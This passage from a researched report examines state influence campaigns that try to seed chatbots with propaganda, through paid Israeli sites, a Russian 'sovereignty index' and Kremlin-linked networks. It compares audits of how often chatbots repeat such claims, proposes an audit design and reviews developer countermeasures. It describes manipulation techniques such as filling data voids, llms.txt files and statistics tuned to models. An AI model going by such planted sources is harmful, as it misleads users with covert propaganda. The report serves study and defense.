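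Almost every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports are dry and cite bodies such as the World Bank and Amnesty International, but they arrange the evidence to weaken criticism of Israel. The Guardian found that 20 of them make the point that no court has issued a final verdict on the genocide accusation. One academic study of antisemitic Facebook comments appears 454 times across 88 reports.

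404 Media reported that the site also has a file, llms.txt, that makes the site easier for language models to read. Piro, the advertising firm that runs Hanover, sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and two invoices in its US filings total $1 million. An analyst at the misinformation tracker NewsGuard told Responsible Statecraft (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 2026) that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, both of which Hanover supplies.

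Chatbots do not necessarily use material published for them. The better evidence on whether they do concerns older websites by Clock Tower X, another firm working for Israel. Its team built nine sites and tested them on a simulated AI platform, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). In July 2026, Drop Site News asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States. Perplexity answered yes, with one of the firm's sites as its top source, and did not mention that Israel had paid for the site. This account comes from YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), whose unnamed author used Claude for research and drafting. One answer shows that a chatbot can cite such a site, but not how often this happens.

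Responsible Statecraft goes further, writing that, according to Drop Site, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini "had been successfully trained on" data from the firm's sites. Outsiders can rarely establish that, because a chatbot that repeats a website's wording without a link may have learned the text in training or may have retrieved the page while answering and failed to cite it.

IBI's method was very different from Hanover's. Most of the IBI articles that OpenAI sampled were copied from other people's work, which is a poor way to get a message into a chatbot's answers. A chatbot searching for one of these articles can often find the original, and if it retrieves IBI's copy instead, it will repeat the real author's argument rather than Russia's. The copies make more sense as a way to impress people who browse the site briefly.

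The index suits chatbots much better than the country reports, which are openly polemical. It gives an exact number for almost every country, on a question for which few other sources give one. The reports might still turn up in answers to narrow questions about a country's sovereignty.

### What the audits measured

The highest recent figures come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

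One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Mistral gave a different answer all eight times, ranging from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. That answer would leave a reader quite well informed, but it still repeats the claim. If the researchers asked every question eight times, the 128 answers come from only 16 questions, and a different choice of topics could have changed the percentages considerably.

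The lowest figures come from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern:

- 13 prompts × 4 chatbots × 4 copies × 2 cities = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites. Only four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim, but just one of the other 30 explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented such sites as part of a dispute between "conflicting reports".

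NewsGuard's results fall in between. In 2024 it gave ten chatbots 57 prompts each, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Of the 570 answers, 152 repeated a false Russian story, 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, and 389 contained no misinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and combined falsehoods that chatbots repeated with falsehoods they flagged.

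The closest parallel to IBI is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that researchers at the British think tank Demos questioned five models in English, French and German about 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. All five cited the foundation favourably at least once. *AI Manipulation*, by Carl Miller, one of the researchers, puts the total at 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, or about 500, the model endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

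*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, used 300 queries in five languages and found Russian state-attributed content in 18% of answers. The table compares the audits. A dash means the available accounts give no total.

| Audit | Questions about | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre) | False Russian stories | 570 answers | 27% repeated the story without a disclaimer, 5% with one |
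| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Alyukov and colleagues) | Claims from the Pravda network | – | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network, some widely debunked | 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited the network |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Queries with neutral to malicious wording | 300 queries | 18% contained Russian state-attributed content |
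| Demos, 2026 (Nilsson-Julien) | Claims by a fake human rights group | 3,000 answers | 16.6% could serve the propagandists |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 answers | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 5% and 70% comes from what the researchers counted. GDI's headline figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. As shares of all 128 answers, these come to:

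- Claude: 70% × 28% = about 20%
- Mistral: 71% × 48% = about 34%

These figures are closer to the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but still several times higher. The choice of topics probably explains much of the remaining difference. GDI looked only at data voids, whereas Alyukov and colleagues included three claims that reputable media had widely debunked. None of the answers about those three claims cited the Pravda network. Of the 34 answers that cited it, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to prompts that matched obscure details in Pravda stories.

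Results also vary by model. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported disinformation in 13.5% of its answers, and nearly all the answers containing Pravda links came from Copilot. An Estonian benchmark described by The Decoder ranked Anthropic's models at the top and Mistral's in the bottom third. The testers switched off web search, so the benchmark only shows how well models reject propaganda without retrieving web pages. Demos tested some models in forms that ordinary users would not have encountered. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that its model in the study had been available only to developers and had since been retired, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

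Alyukov and colleagues conclude that citations of Kremlin sites reflect gaps in information rather than manipulation. Their results are evidence against the idea that Russia has broadly influenced chatbots' answers by flooding the web. But manipulation can also create gaps. An operator who invents a story about a village can supply the only pages on a topic that no reliable outlet has covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some data voids may be artificial. In *AI and Data Voids*, NewsGuard's own analyst, Sadeghi (2025), also blames gaps in online information but emphasizes that propagandists exploit them.

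None of the audits shows how often ordinary users get such answers, because the researchers chose the questions. Suppose that one in 100 questions about the war in Ukraine falls into a data void, and that chatbots repeat a Russian claim in 70% of their answers to those questions and never otherwise. Only 0.7% of all answers about the war would then repeat a Russian claim. Similarly, a chatbot could cite IBI's index nearly every time someone asked about sovereignty rankings and still show it to very few people, because hardly anyone asks.

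### How to test chatbots on IBI

A small audit could settle whether chatbots cite the institute now. It would need three sets of questions:

- questions that name IBI, such as "What is the Burke Sovereignty Index?"
- questions that the index answers, such as "Which countries are the most sovereign?"
- political questions that match its reports, such as "Has France lost its independence under Macron?"

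With ten questions in each set, five chatbots and eight repetitions, the researchers would collect 1,200 answers. They would record whether each answer linked to IBI or a site that republished its work, repeated a score or an argument, or mentioned the Russian operation. They could also ask about a small but genuine index to see whether chatbots cite IBI's index unusually often.

The questions that do not name IBI matter most, because someone who asks about the institute by name has already heard of it, and since August a web search for the name should find OpenAI's report. A question about Portugal's sovereignty might still lead to the index without any warning. If none of the 400 answers in the second set cited IBI, the true rate for those questions would probably be below about 1%. The usual upper limit for independent answers is 0.75% (3 ÷ 400), but repetitions of the same question are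 not fully independent, so the real limit would be somewhat higher.

Running the audit again with web search switched off would help show whether chatbots learned the material in training or retrieved it from the web. The index gives Portugal about 472.4 points out of 700, which a model is very unlikely to guess. If a model produced that number without searching, it almost certainly learned it in training, either from IBI or from an article that quoted the score. Hackers replaced the site in October, and any chatbot that described a "Boxer Sovereignty Index" that week had probably just retrieved the hacked page.

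Chatbots' answers from before the exposure are harder to check, because nobody can search the web as it was in July 2026. The developers may have records of them. OpenAI could count how many times ChatGPT linked to IBI's website before 25 August and publish the total, which would be a better measure than any audit of this kind.

### What developers do about it

Meta filters its training data to exclude content from known influence operations and sources linked to espionage. This protects only models trained after someone has identified an operation, so it could not have excluded IBI's site during the year before its exposure. A filter based on web addresses would also miss the index's scores published on Foreign Policy Blogs and any fake papers on academic platforms. A model would lose almost nothing without IBI's copied articles, since the originals are still available.

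Filtering a chatbot's training data does not stop it from retrieving such sites in a web search. As a possible remedy, GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to show a difference either way. Websites not on the list may have repeated the same claims, which would also be a problem for anyone trying to block the Burke index.

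Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines flag searches that fall into a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots. Such a warning could have helped with IBI even before August 2026, because telling users that almost no independent source had written about the index would not have required knowing about the operators in Russia.
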